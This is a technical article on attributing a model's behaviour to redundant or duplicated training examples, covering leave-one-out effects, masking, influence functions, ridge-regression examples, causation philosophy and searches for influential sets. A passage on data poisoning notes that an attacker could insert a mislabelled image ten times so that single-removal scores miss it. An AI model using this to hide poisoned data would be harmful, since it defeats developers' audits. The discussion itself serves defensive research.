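# Duplicate and redundant training examples: assigning credit when no single one is necessary

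## When several training examples cause one behaviour

Training-data attribution assigns training examples shares of the credit for something a trained model does, such as a correct answer, a mistake or a passage reproduced word for word. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists among the uses of attribution model debugging, choosing training data, and crediting and compensating people who hold rights in the data.

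The usual way to measure how much a training example contributed to a behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. This works badly when the training data are redundant. Suppose a language model learned that a small railway museum opened in 1931 from ten news sites that all reprinted one press release under different headlines. If any one of the ten articles is removed and the model is retrained, it still gives the date, because nine remain. If all ten are removed, it no longer does. Removing the articles one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, even though together they are the model's only source for the date.

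### Measuring what an example adds

Write D for the full training set and S for any subset of it. A value function v gives, for each S, the strength of the behaviour in a model that trains on S alone. In the museum case v(S) could be the probability that the model answers 1931. *STRIDE* (2026) frames attribution in the same way, as the study of a set function, and tracks the loss on a target example (a number that falls as the model's prediction improves). Three quantities follow from v:

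- The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is what i adds when it joins S.
- The leave-one-out effect of i is v(D) − v(D \ {i}), the drop in strength when i alone goes missing from the full set.
- The group effect of a set G is v(D) − v(D \ G), the drop when all of G goes missing at once.

The leave-one-out effect is therefore one of an example's many marginal contributions, the one it makes when all the other training examples are already present. Much of the disagreement over duplicates is about whether that is the right point at which to measure. Papers that track loss reverse the order of subtraction, so that a helpful example still gets a positive score. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) does this.

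Because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, training on the same S yields a somewhat different model each time, so it makes sense to read v(S) as an average over many runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small network was trained on a regression dataset with one example left out at a time, and the predicted effects were compared with the measured ones. In individual runs the two hardly correlated, because noise swamped the differences. The averages over many runs did differ slightly, and the prediction method detected those differences. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed for one example is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times the training.

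Retraining a large language model once for every training document is infeasible. An influence function instead uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the finished model to estimate how the model would change if one example counted slightly less in training. This is a first-order estimate of the leave-one-out effect, so even an accurate estimate has the same flaws as leave-one-out.

### The ten copies

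The museum case becomes easier to reason about with the noise stripped out and the articles made identical. Let the training set contain ten copies of one document, and let

v(S) = 1 if S contains at least one copy, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

With all ten copies present, v is 1, and with any nine it is still 1, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0. With all ten removed, v is 0, so the group effect is 1 − 0 = 1, even though the individual effects sum to 0.

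Redundant examples hide one another's effect, so each looks unimportant when tested alone. This is called masking, and it also occurs in regression, where outliers can conceal each other. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains masking by dividing what an example contributes into unique information, which no other example contains, and shared information. Deleting an example removes only its unique information, and an exact copy has none.

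The same ten copies are overvalued if each is scored by the effect of adding it to a training set that contains none of them. Each copy then scores 1, for a total of 10, although adding all ten together also has an effect of only 1. A sum of individual effects is therefore too small when measured by removing single copies from the full set, and too large when measured by adding single copies to a set with none. Both errors occur in practice. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples usually have a larger effect as a group than the sum of their individual effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error in data selection, where two near-duplicates each look highly influential but adding both does little more than adding one. Standard influence functions score a group by summing its members' scores, and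 Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation. The effects of actual retraining are not additive.

Each of the ten copies is sufficient for the behaviour, but none is necessary. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this distinction to separate influence methods, most of which look for necessary examples, from coresets, which are small subsets that can stand in for a whole training set. When pruning data, a good coreset would keep one copy and drop nine, whereas removing every example with a leave-one-out effect of zero would drop all ten and lose the fact. The pattern also occurs outside made-up functions. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), records with near-duplicates had about a third as much influence on their own prediction as unique records had, yet were easier to extract from the model.

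### Copies, near-duplicates and unlike examples

Redundant examples are examples that can stand in for one another in producing a behaviour, and they need not look alike.

Exact copies are the simple case. Swapping one for another leaves v unchanged, so nothing in v could justify giving them different shares.

Near-duplicates differ slightly, so grouping them requires a measure of distance, such as the proportion of words that differ, and a cut-off. Different cut-offs produce different groups. If article A is within the cut-off of B, and B is within the cut-off of C, but A and C are too far apart, it is unclear whether there is one group or two. Near-duplicates are common even when nobody plants them. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) examined pairs of images in which a training image strongly influenced the prediction on a test image. When the influence score exceeded 0.4, the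 two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, especially in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled images.

Similar examples are not always redundant. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples with the same label give diminishing returns, while two similar examples with different labels help more together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a photograph of a wolf and an almost identical photograph of a husky, each correctly labelled, help the classifier learn the boundary between the two animals, and neither can replace the other.

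Examples that teach the same thing but look different are harder to find, because comparing their texts may not reveal them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, which dozens of differently worded articles may state. The paper's benchmark counts all documents that support the same fact as redundant, whatever their wording. The two gradient-based methods that performed best with one supporting document per fact got worse as the number of supporting documents rose to fifty.

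Grammar is a less clear case. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed every instance of constructions like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus and found that their models could still handle them, apparently by learning from related constructions. In the same year, Oba and colleagues found that models learned invented words from direct evidence but failed to generalise from indirect evidence. Whether different kinds of examples can replace each other therefore has to be tested case by case. The measured effect of a group also depends on which examples it includes. If the museum's date also appears in a tourist brochure left out of the group, removing all ten articles may change nothing, because the brochure masks their combined effect just as the articles mask each other's.

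### When one copy is enough, and when each copy helps

In the ten-copies case, the behaviour is absent with no copies and fully present with one or more. Real behaviour may need several copies, or grow stronger with each. The table gives the effects for five simple functions of c, the number of the ten copies that are present.

| How v depends on c | Leave-one-out effect of each copy | Sum over ten copies | Group effect |
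|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five copies are enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each copy closes half the remaining gap: v = 1 − (1/2)^c | about 0.001 | about 0.01 | about 0.999 |
| Each copy adds a tenth: v = c/10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten copies are needed | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The copies are equally alike in every row, but the rows differ in whether the behaviour has levelled off by the tenth copy. Where it has, the copies mask each other. Where each copy adds a tenth of the effect, there is no masking, and removing one copy at a time gives a sensible answer. In the row with a threshold of five, no single copy is necessary or sufficient.

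Which row fits a language model learning a fact is an empirical question. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on factual questions correlates strongly with how often the relevant entities appear together in the training corpus. A smooth curve across thousands of facts could mean that the model learns each fact gradually, but it could also mean that the model learns each one abruptly, at a different count.

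### Two rocks and one window

Philosophers have argued about redundant causes for decades, mostly because such causes are a problem for the natural idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. They distinguish two situations.

An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough to produce it. For example, two people throw rocks at a window, and both rocks hit it at the same instant. The window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the simple test of whether the effect would have happened without it.

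In preemption, one cause produces the effect and keeps a backup from producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) uses an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where it stood. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so again neither throw is a cause by the simple test. Yet almost everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle. People agree less about simultaneous causes, and David Lewis, who gave the counterfactual theory its best-known form, thought judgements about them were too unclear to test a theory with.

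A value function is the same whether Suzy's rock lands before Billy's or both land together. No rocks give 0, and one or both give 1. But training happens in steps. Copies in the same step push on the model at once, like the rocks that land together. If the copies come in different steps, an early one may teach the fact and leave the later ones little to do. A formula from Yu and colleagues makes this plausible. The gradient of the usual training loss, which sets the size of the push, contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the correct next token, so a copy that arrives when p is 0.99 pushes very weakly. In practice, the first copy probably raises p only part of the way and the next few raise it the rest, so this case falls between the two with rocks.

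*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies both terms to components inside neural networks, where switching off one component can activate a backup. It also describes simultaneous redundant causes as rare in the real world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia likewise treats overdetermination as relatively rare. Training data differ because the same press release, joke or licence text can occur in them many times.

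Causes can also be unequal. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines Jane and Julie poisoning Bob. If each gives him a lethal dose, both caused his death, though neither dose was necessary. Both also caused it if each gives him half a lethal dose, though neither dose was sufficient. If Jane gives half a lethal dose and Julie a full one, formal theories of causation disagree about whether Jane was a cause. Dyrkolbotn then varies Jane's dose and notes that most people would hesitate to call her a cause at 1 per cent of a lethal dose but not at 99 per cent, with no obvious place to draw the line in between. Similarly, a training set could contain one article that gives the museum's opening year and another that only places it in the early 1930s.

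### Six views of the credit

For the ten copies, six views give different accounts of who should get what:

- An example earns its leave-one-out effect and nothing more, so each copy gets 0.
- Credit belongs to the redundant examples as a set, which gets 1, and there need be no further fact about what any one copy deserves.
- Each copy is a cause of the behaviour, because it would have been enough without the other nine, though its degree of responsibility may shrink as the number of backups grows.
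- Each copy earns its marginal contribution averaged over the many subsets it could have joined, which gives identical copies identical shares.
- Credit goes to the copy or copies whose training steps actually changed the model, in keeping with the kind of causation that Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, calls production and distinguishes from mere dependence.
- A rule for sharing out credit should leave a contributor who submits ten copies no better off than one who submits a single copy.

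## Credit as the effect of removing one example

The first of the six views credits each training example only with its leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace this measure to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics in 1982. Many newer attribution methods try to estimate it. Each of the ten museum articles gets almost no credit under this rule, and the rule's defenders think that is correct.

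### Why a copy might deserve almost nothing

Leave-one-out credit is a testable prediction. If an article scores 0.001, retraining without it should weaken the behaviour by 0.001 on average. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the measure's biggest strength is its simplicity. Laypeople can understand it, it works with any kind of model, and researchers have used it to check whether algorithmic decisions are fair.

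Suppose one of the ten news sites asks the developer to delete its article about the museum. The developer wants to know what the model will lose, and the site may want to know whether the model will stop giving the date. The leave-one-out effect shows that the model loses nothing and still answers 1931. If the article were credited with a tenth of the behaviour, and the developer used that to predict the effect of deletion, the prediction would be wrong. Machine unlearning methods try to produce the model that retraining without an example would have produced, but with less computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that such methods could also reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out effects, since deletion and attribution compare the same two models.

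Tiny leave-one-out effects for every record don't show that a model is private. Differential privacy, the best-known privacy guarantee for single records, limits how much the outcome of training can change when one record is added or removed, and this limit must hold for every possible dataset. The leave-one-out effect measures the change only for the actual dataset. In the example worked out below, the tenth copy of a record changes a prediction by 0.001, but the first copy changes it by 0.909.

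A defender of this rule can add that the actual training set is the one that matters. Other rules average over subsets that nobody will train on, and a developer deciding whether to keep a document has no obvious reason to care about those subsets. The tenth copy of a document is dispensable, and its low score reflects that.

The scores that masking makes small also take the most retraining to confirm. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so detecting an effect of 0.001 takes about 10,000 times as many runs as detecting an effect of 0.1.

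### Ten copies and one weight

The step function for the ten copies gave each of them a leave-one-out effect of exactly 0. A model with a single weight w shows what happens when learning is gradual. It multiplies an input x by w to predict a value y, and its training data consist of c copies of the example x = 1, y = 1. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λw², which pulls the weight towards zero:

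c(1 − w)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = c/(c + λ), which is also the prediction at x = 1. With λ = 0.1 and c = 10, the prediction is 10/10.1, or 0.990. With nine copies it is 9/9.1, or 0.989. The leave-one-out effect of a copy is the difference:

c/(c + λ) − (c − 1)/(c − 1 + λ) = λ/((c + λ)(c − 1 + λ)) = 0.1/(10.1 × 9.1) ≈ 0.0011

With no copies, the penalty keeps w at 0, so the effect of removing all ten is the full 0.990. That is 910 times the effect of removing one copy. The ten single effects add up to 0.011, about 1.1 per cent of the effect of removing all ten.

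The size of this gap depends on the penalty λ, because the single effects sum to a fraction λ/(c − 1 + λ) of the joint effect. If λ is 10 instead of 0.1, the model predicts only 0.5, each copy has an effect of 0.026, and the ten effects sum to 53 per cent of the joint effect. The strong penalty keeps the model from fitting the example fully, so the tenth copy still raises the prediction noticeably. With the weak penalty, the first copy alone brings the prediction to 0.909, and the other nine together add only 0.081.

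### Leverage and the ratio of 910

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general version of this result for linear regression with any number of weights. It uses a quantity called leverage. The leverage h of a training example is the amount by which the model's prediction for that example moves when the example's own label moves by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1. In the one-weight model,

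h = x²/N, where N = Σx² + λ

and the sum runs over all the training examples. One copy has a leverage of 1/10.1, or 0.099. The ten together have 0.99, so the copies determine almost all of the prediction at x = 1 and the penalty determines the rest.

The ratio takes only a few lines to derive. Write z for Σxy. The fitted weight satisfies Nw = z. Removing k copies takes kx² away from N and kxy away from z, so the new weight w′ satisfies

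(N − kx²)w′ = z − kxy

The old weight satisfies (N − kx²)w = z − kx²w. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

w − w′ = kxe/(N − kx²)

where e = y − xw is the residual, the error that the full model still makes on a copy. Multiplying by x and dividing top and bottom by N turns this into the fall in the prediction at x:

khe/(1 − kh)

Removing one copy therefore lowers the prediction by he/(1 − h), and removing all c copies lowers it by che/(1 − ch). Dividing the second by the first gives

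group effect / single effect = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

This is Proposition 3.4 of Hu and colleagues. They prove it for regression without a penalty and note that their results extend to ridge regression. In the ridge example the ratio is 10 × 0.901/0.0099 = 910, which matches the direct calculation. The ratio is the same for a prediction at any other input, because changing the input scales both effects by the same factor.

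For two or more copies, the ratio is always greater than c, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1. When ch is near 1, the copies are almost the only data determining the model's prediction at that point. If plenty of other data also constrain that prediction, h is small and the ratio is close to c. For example, ten copies with a leverage of 0.001 each have a ratio of 10.09, so their single effects sum to 99 per cent of their joint effect. The joint effect is then usually small, because the other data would keep the prediction about the same without the copies. Individual scores are most misleading when a group of copies is the only source for something, as the ten articles are for the museum's opening date.

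Masking can also change how examples rank. Hu and colleagues construct a small dataset with two pairs of similar points. One pair has large residuals, and its members have the largest leave-one-out effects in the dataset. The other pair has high leverage and smaller individual effects, but removing it changes the test prediction more than removing any other two points, so the leave-one-out ranking would select the wrong pair. They prove that the same reversal can occur with groups of identical copies of any size.

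### What influence functions give for copies

Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the calculation. It multiplies the gradient of the example's loss by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves around the fitted parameters, then extrapolates linearly to the point where the example has zero weight.

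In the ridge example, the influence score is h × e, the leverage of a copy times its residual. The model predicts 0.990 where the label is 1, so the residual is 0.0099. The score is 0.099 × 0.0099, or 0.00098, about 10 per cent below the true leave-one-out effect of 0.00109. Both are small because the ten copies have already brought the prediction almost to its target. Each copy has little residual left, so giving one less weight would hardly change the model.

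The 10 per cent shortfall comes from the example's leverage, h. Removing an example also changes the curvature of the loss, which the straight-line estimate ignores, and in linear regression the true effect is 1/(1 − h) times the estimate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds this correction into the score. In the ridge example, 1 − h is 0.901, and dividing the estimate of 0.00098 by it gives the exact leave-one-out effect of 0.00109.

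The correction matters far more when an example is unique. With a single copy and λ = 0.1, the leverage is 0.909 and the residual is 0.091. The plain influence function estimates that removing the copy will lower the prediction by 0.083, but the actual drop is 0.909. Rescaling multiplies the estimate by 11, which gives the correct value. The paper's main experiments used logistic regressions trained on image, audio and text data, and removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training examples at a time. The rescaled scores were closer to the results of retraining in essentially every case, and the plain scores were usually too low.

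Rescaling doesn't remove masking, however. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores, as standard influence functions do. They consider this an advantage because a user can compute the scores once and combine them for any group. The table compares the estimates with the true effect of removing some or all of the ten copies.

| Copies removed | True fall in the prediction | Sum of influence scores | Sum of rescaled scores |
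|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.0097 | 0.0049 | 0.0054 |
| 9 | 0.0810 | 0.0088 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.9901 | 0.0098 | 0.0109 |

The rescaled score is exact for removing one copy but about 90 times too small for removing all ten. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on their method's error, but it applies only up to a certain number of removals, which falls as the training examples overlap more. They expect little overlap in models with many parameters, because different examples then tend to pull the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. Copies, however, pull in the same direction. For the ridge example, their formula gives a limit of 4.55, so the bound covers removing four of the ten copies. Their method also did well in experiments that removed clusters of neighbouring photographs, but those photographs still differ from one another, so the results don't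 settle what happens with exact copies.

A more accurate method, the Newton step, recalculates the curvature with the whole group removed. In the ridge example it gives the exact group effect of 0.990. But it needs a new matrix inversion for every group, and its results for single examples don't add up to its results for groups. For clusters of similar examples, Hu and colleagues recommend a second-order estimate, which takes less computation. The factor 1/(1 − kh) equals the infinite sum 1 + kh + (kh)² + …, of which an influence function keeps only the first term and the second-order estimate keeps the first two. The second term helps when kh is small. For all ten copies, however, kh is 0.99 and the full sum is 101, so two terms recover only 2 per cent of the true effect. Recovering 90 per cent would take more than 230 terms.

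The usual tests of attribution methods may not expose this failure. One popular test, the Linear Datamodeling Score, sums a method's scores for the examples in each of many random subsets of the training data, then checks how well the sums predict the behaviour of models trained on those subsets. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high score shows that a method is better or only that it fits the test's assumption that effects add. If the subsets are random halves of the data, all ten copies are missing from only about one subset in 1,024, so the test almost never includes a model trained without the fact.

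Nearest-neighbour methods have the same difficulty for a different reason. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a shortcut by Jia and colleagues (2021), who replace the model with a classifier in which the k most similar training examples vote, and compute exact leave-one-out effects for that classifier. Jia and colleagues found that the resulting rankings generally resembled those from retraining. But if k is 5 and the ten most similar examples are copies of one another, removing one of the five voters brings in another copy, and the vote doesn't change.

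### Lewis's theory of causation

The philosophical counterpart of leave-one-out credit is David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) starts from a definition that David Hume gave in the eighteenth century, that the effect would never have existed without the cause. Lewis calls this relation causal dependence and interprets it by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The effect depends on the cause if some world in which neither occurs is more like the actual world than any world in which the effect occurs without the cause.

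Retraining without one example is a practical version of this comparison. The developer removes one document, keeps the rest of the data and the training procedure the same, and looks at what the model does. Lewis deliberately leaves it somewhat vague how to weigh similarities between worlds, but a developer has to decide, for example, whether to reuse the same random seed and whether another document should fill the empty place in the batch. For an effect as small as 0.0011, these choices could easily matter more than the missing copy.

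Lewis argues that causation is broader than causal dependence because it passes along chains. If d depends on c and e depends on d, then c is a cause of e even if e would have happened without c. No such chain runs from any one of the ten copies to the answer 1931. Each copy changes the weights a little during training, but the answer doesn't depend on that change, because the other nine copies would have led the model to the same answer.

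Whether an example counts as a cause also depends on how precisely the effect is described. In a footnote, Lewis distinguishes the death Socrates actually died from other deaths he might have died. If Socrates had fled and been eaten by a lion, he would still have died, but his death would have been a different event. In the ridge example, the prediction would not be exactly 0.990 without the tenth copy, but it would still round to 1. Each copy is therefore a cause of the prediction being exactly 0.990, but none is a cause of it rounding to 1.

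Lewis wanted a broad notion of causation, on which something either is or isn't one of the causes, and he declined to say what makes one cause the main one. His theory therefore doesn't produce shares of credit. His view that judgements about simultaneous causes are unclear gives leave-one-out credit some support, since a score near zero then doesn't contradict those judgements. But ordinary judgement is much clearer about the ten copies together, since the model wouldn't give the date without them.

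### Scores that leave most of the effect unassigned

The main objection to leave-one-out credit is that it leaves almost all of the joint effect unassigned, about 99 per cent in the ridge example and all of it in the museum case.

This matters when a developer is looking for the source of a fault. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a classifier that separates trucks from automobiles, added a test image to its training data with the wrong label, and estimated how much removing the image would change the model's prediction for it. The rescaled score was much closer to the true effect than the plain influence function, which tended to underestimate it. They don't expect their method to be a secure defence against data poisoning in general. An attacker might get around it by inserting the mislabelled image ten times. Removing any one copy could then have very little effect, so even an exact leave-one-out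 score would be no better at exposing the copies than a poor estimate.

Defenders can reply that a leave-one-out effect measures what happens when one article is removed and the other nine stay, and was never meant to be a share of the credit. Adding ten such effects doesn't give the effect of removing all ten articles, which the developer should measure by removing them together. If the press office that wrote the release asks for it to be deleted everywhere, the relevant effect is that of removing all ten, which is 0.990 in the ridge version of the case. If one news site makes the request, the relevant effect is that of removing its article alone. On this reply, the two numbers don't conflict because they apply to different decisions.

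The reply works well when a decision fixes the unit in advance, as a deletion request usually does. It works less well for someone who wants to know why the model outputs 1931 and doesn't know which documents mention the museum. Hammoudeh and Lowd extend leave-one-out to leave-m-out, which removes every possible group of m examples, but the number of groups grows too quickly with m to try them all. A million documents contain about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten, so a developer would need an algorithm that searches for the right set.

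Larger units can also mask each other. Suppose two news agencies each supplied five of the ten copies in the ridge example. Removing either agency's copies lowers the prediction by 0.0097, and removing both lowers it by 0.990. The two separate effects sum to about 2 per cent of the joint effect, only slightly more than the 1.1 per cent for single copies. To avoid masking, the unit has to include every source that could substitute for the others, and the developer may not know about all of them.

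Identifying the right group to credit doesn't determine each member's share. If the ten news sites are owed a payment for teaching the model the date, as they might be in a market for training data, someone has to decide how to divide it. Leave-one-out effects support an equal split only because all ten articles score the same. They provide no basis for making the payments add up to the articles' combined effect.

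## Credit to the whole set of redundant examples

The model still answers 1931 if one of the ten museum articles is removed from its training data, but not if all ten are. The collective view is consistent with both results because it gives all the credit for the answer to the ten articles as a set. A single article gets credit only as a member of that set.

### The cluster as the cause

In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that when an effect is overdetermined and even a detailed causal story gives no reason to prefer one candidate cause to another, the cause is the cluster of candidates. On this view, when two rocks hit a window at the same instant, the cause is the pair of throws. The window would still have broken if either throw had been missing, but not if both had been, so the pair passes the simple test of necessity, which each throw fails on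 its own.

The set's credit is still a prediction that retraining can check, which was the main attraction of leave-one-out credit. It also doesn't depend on the number of copies, so if an eleventh site reprints the press release, the set grows but its credit stays at 1. Because the copies are interchangeable, a collectivist sees no reason to expect a hidden fact about which one taught the model the date.

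The view needs a rule for where the set ends. Removing the ten articles and a soup recipe also has an effect of 1, but the recipe deserves no credit. One repair is to credit only a minimal set, meaning one with no smaller part that has the same group effect. If one copy is enough for the behaviour, the only minimal set is all ten articles. If the behaviour needs at least five copies, removing any six of the ten leaves too few, so every set of six is minimal, and there are 210 of them. A collectivist could credit everything that appears in some minimal set, which includes all ten copies, but that larger set isn't itself minimal.

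### Schaffer's reply

Jonathan Schaffer argued the opposite in *Overdetermining Causes* (2003). He held that each rock throw is individually a cause of the shattering, not only the two together.

One argument for this starts with a case in which Billy never threw. Suzy's rock follows the same path and strikes the glass just as hard, and everyone agrees that her throw broke the window. Adding Billy's throw changes nothing about hers, so it would be strange if it stopped hers from being a cause. Another argument is that a collectivist has to explain why Suzy's throw belongs to the cluster and the cough of a bystander as the rocks flew doesn't, which seems to require some fact about what her throw did.

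The collectivist can answer the argument about the cough by requiring sets to be minimal, which excludes the cough because dropping it never changes a set's effect. The argument from Suzy's unchanged rock is harder to answer, but it applies only partly to training. Rocks that land together don't weaken each other's flight, but a copy of an article that arrives late in training changes the weights less than it would have alone. Schaffer's case is therefore strongest for copies that the model sees in the same training step.

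The two positions can agree that the whole set gets a credit of 1, but they differ on whether one news site's article taught the model the date. Mackie would say that the ten articles did so together, while Schaffer would say that this article did, and so did each of the others. If the site then receives a tenth of a payment, a collectivist sees this share as the result of a rule for dividing the set's credit, as partners divide a firm's profit, and not as a measure of anything the article caused alone.

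### Masking in regression diagnostics

Anyone who credits the whole set still has to find it. Statisticians have long faced this problem in regression. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch discussed masking in *Regression Diagnostics* (1980) and suggested a stepwise procedure that removes outliers one at a time. Atkinson returned to the problem in *Masking Unmasked* (1986).

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, describe masking as a false negative, in which a test misses an influential point, and swamping as a false positive, in which the test flags an ordinary point because influential ones have distorted the comparison. For each point, they draw many random subsets of the other data, measure the point's influence relative to each subset, and record the largest and smallest values. The largest value helps uncover masked points, and the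 smallest helps avoid swamping.

For a museum article, the largest value would stand out only if some subset omitted the other nine copies. A random half of the data would do this about once in 512 draws, so random deletion works for small clusters but becomes impractical for large ones.

### Why a ranking misses the copies

The problem can also be stated as a search for the most influential set of size k, which Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, define as the k examples whose joint removal changes a chosen quantity the most. Checking every set is rarely possible. They calculate that checking all sets of 10 from 100 examples would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set.

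An alternative that takes less computation is to score each example individually and take the k highest scores. An extension of the ridge example shows how this fails. It keeps the ten copies at x = 1, y = 1 and the penalty λ = 0.1, and adds forty minor examples at x = 0.1. Half have the label 0.299 and half have −0.101, so they lie 0.2 above and 0.2 below the fitted line. Their effects on the fit cancel, and the prediction at x = 1 stays at 0.990.

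Konrad and Kuschnig write the exact effect of removing a set of examples from a one-weight regression as W/G, where W is the sum of x times the residual over the removed examples and G is the sum of x² over the remaining examples, plus λ if there is a penalty. With nothing removed, G is 10 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 10.5.

- A copy contributes 0.0099 to W and takes 1 away from G. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by 0.0099/9.5, or 0.0010.
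- A minor example above the line contributes 0.02 to W and takes only 0.01 away from G. Removing one lowers the prediction by 0.02/10.49, or 0.0019.

A ranking by single effects therefore places all twenty upper minor examples ahead of every copy. Removing the top ten examples lowers the prediction by 0.2/10.4, or 0.019. Removing the ten copies lowers it by 0.099/0.5, or 0.198, about ten times as much.

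The ten copies matter mainly because they make up most of G, which falls from 10.5 to 0.5 only when all ten are removed. A calculation that removes one example at a time from the full data never measures that drop.

### Remove one, refit, rescore

Adaptive greedy removal goes back to a stepwise procedure suggested by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. It removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats, so each score reflects the examples already removed.

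On the data above, the procedure starts badly by removing five upper minor examples, one at a time. It picks the first because its effect is 0.0019, against 0.0010 for a copy. Each removal lowers the line a little, so the residual on the copies grows from 0.0099 to 0.0195 after all five. A copy's effect is then 0.0021, against 0.0019 for another minor example, so the procedure switches to copies. Each copy removed makes removing the next one more damaging, and removing the last causes a fall of 0.31.

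The table shows how far each method lowers the prediction at x = 1.

| Method | Ten removals | Fifteen removals |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking by single effects | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| Adaptive greedy removal | 0.027 | 0.442 |
| Best possible set | 0.198 | 0.442 |

With fifteen removals, the greedy method finds the best set, ten copies and five minor examples, while the ranking removes no copies. With ten removals, the greedy method removes the five minor examples first and then only five copies, achieving about a seventh of the possible effect.

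Hu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general. If the example with the largest individual effect isn't in the most influential set, the greedy method's first choice is wrong, and it can't undo that choice. In their construction with two groups of identical copies, it always fails this way. Their proof that the method succeeds covers only a different case, where two examples partly cancel each other, and only sets of two whose best member is also the best single example. In their experiments, though, the adaptive version beat the one-off ranking at every set size they tried, on a regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression and a small neural network that classified handwritten digits.

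The method fails when the behaviour is a pure step function of the number of copies. If one copy is enough for the full behaviour, all ten copies score exactly 0, so a version that removes only examples with positive scores removes nothing. A version that breaks ties at random would have to remove nine copies by chance before the tenth showed any effect. In neural networks, noise between training runs can similarly hide the early scores.

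### How greedy removal did in six tests

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested seven methods on ordinary linear regressions where removing at most about 1 per cent of the data could reverse the sign of a coefficient. They checked whether each method found a set within that limit whose removal reversed the sign.

Three of the datasets were synthetic. One had 1,000 ordinary points and a single extreme outlier. In another, 1,000 points with a downward trend and a distant clump of ten gave a slope of 0.52; without the clump, the slope was −0.99. In the third, the 1,000 main points had so little horizontal spread that ten distant points determined the slope. The real datasets covered gene expression in mice, house prices in Ames, Iowa, and the measurements of a sparrow species. In the gene data, removing 172 of 65,539 points reversed the sign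 of the slope.

| Method | What it does | Tests failed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| AMIP | Adds up influence-function scores | 5 |
| Additive One-Exact | Adds up exact single effects | 4 |
| Greedy AMIP | Removes by influence score, refits, repeats | 1 |
| Greedy One-Exact | Removes by exact single effect, refits, repeats | 0 |
| NetApprox | Solves many linear programs | 1 |
| FH-Gurobi | Solves one large optimisation problem | 5 |
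| FH-Gurobi, warm start | The same, from a better starting point | 2 |

Greedy AMIP failed on the single outlier because an extreme outlier pulls the line almost through itself. This makes its residual and influence score tiny, so the method removed an ordinary point instead. Scores from exact removal avoid this problem, but adding them up still fails for groups. Huang and colleagues prove this for two neighbouring points that move away from the rest of the data together. The sum of their single effects shrinks to zero, while their joint effect approaches a fixed value that is usually not zero. For example, that value is 2 if the remaining data have a slope of −1.

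Huang and colleagues found no realistic failure of Greedy One-Exact. This doesn't contradict the proof by Hu and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues set an easier task, in which any small set that reversed the sign counted as a success, even if it wasn't the best one. They also report artificial datasets on which greedy methods fail, including one by Moitra and Rohatgi.

The tests covered only linear regression, where refitting takes little compute. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 points with 50 variables, Greedy One-Exact took 76 seconds and AMIP took 0.03 seconds. For a large language model, each refit would be another training run, and exposing ten copies of an example would take at least ten rounds of these runs.

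### An exact search and its definitions

Konrad and Kuschnig avoid the greedy method's early mistakes by maximizing W/G directly. Their algorithm scores each example as w + ηc, where w is its contribution to W, c is its x², and η is the current estimate of the largest achievable effect. It selects the k examples with the highest scores, sets η to the effect of removing them, and repeats until the set stops changing.

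On the ridge data with k = 10, the algorithm starts with η = 0 and picks ten minor examples, as the ranking did. Their joint effect sets η to 0.019. A copy now scores 0.0099 + 0.019 × 1 = 0.029, while a minor example scores 0.020 because its c is only 0.01. The algorithm therefore switches to the ten copies, η rises to 0.198, and the next round picks the same ten copies.

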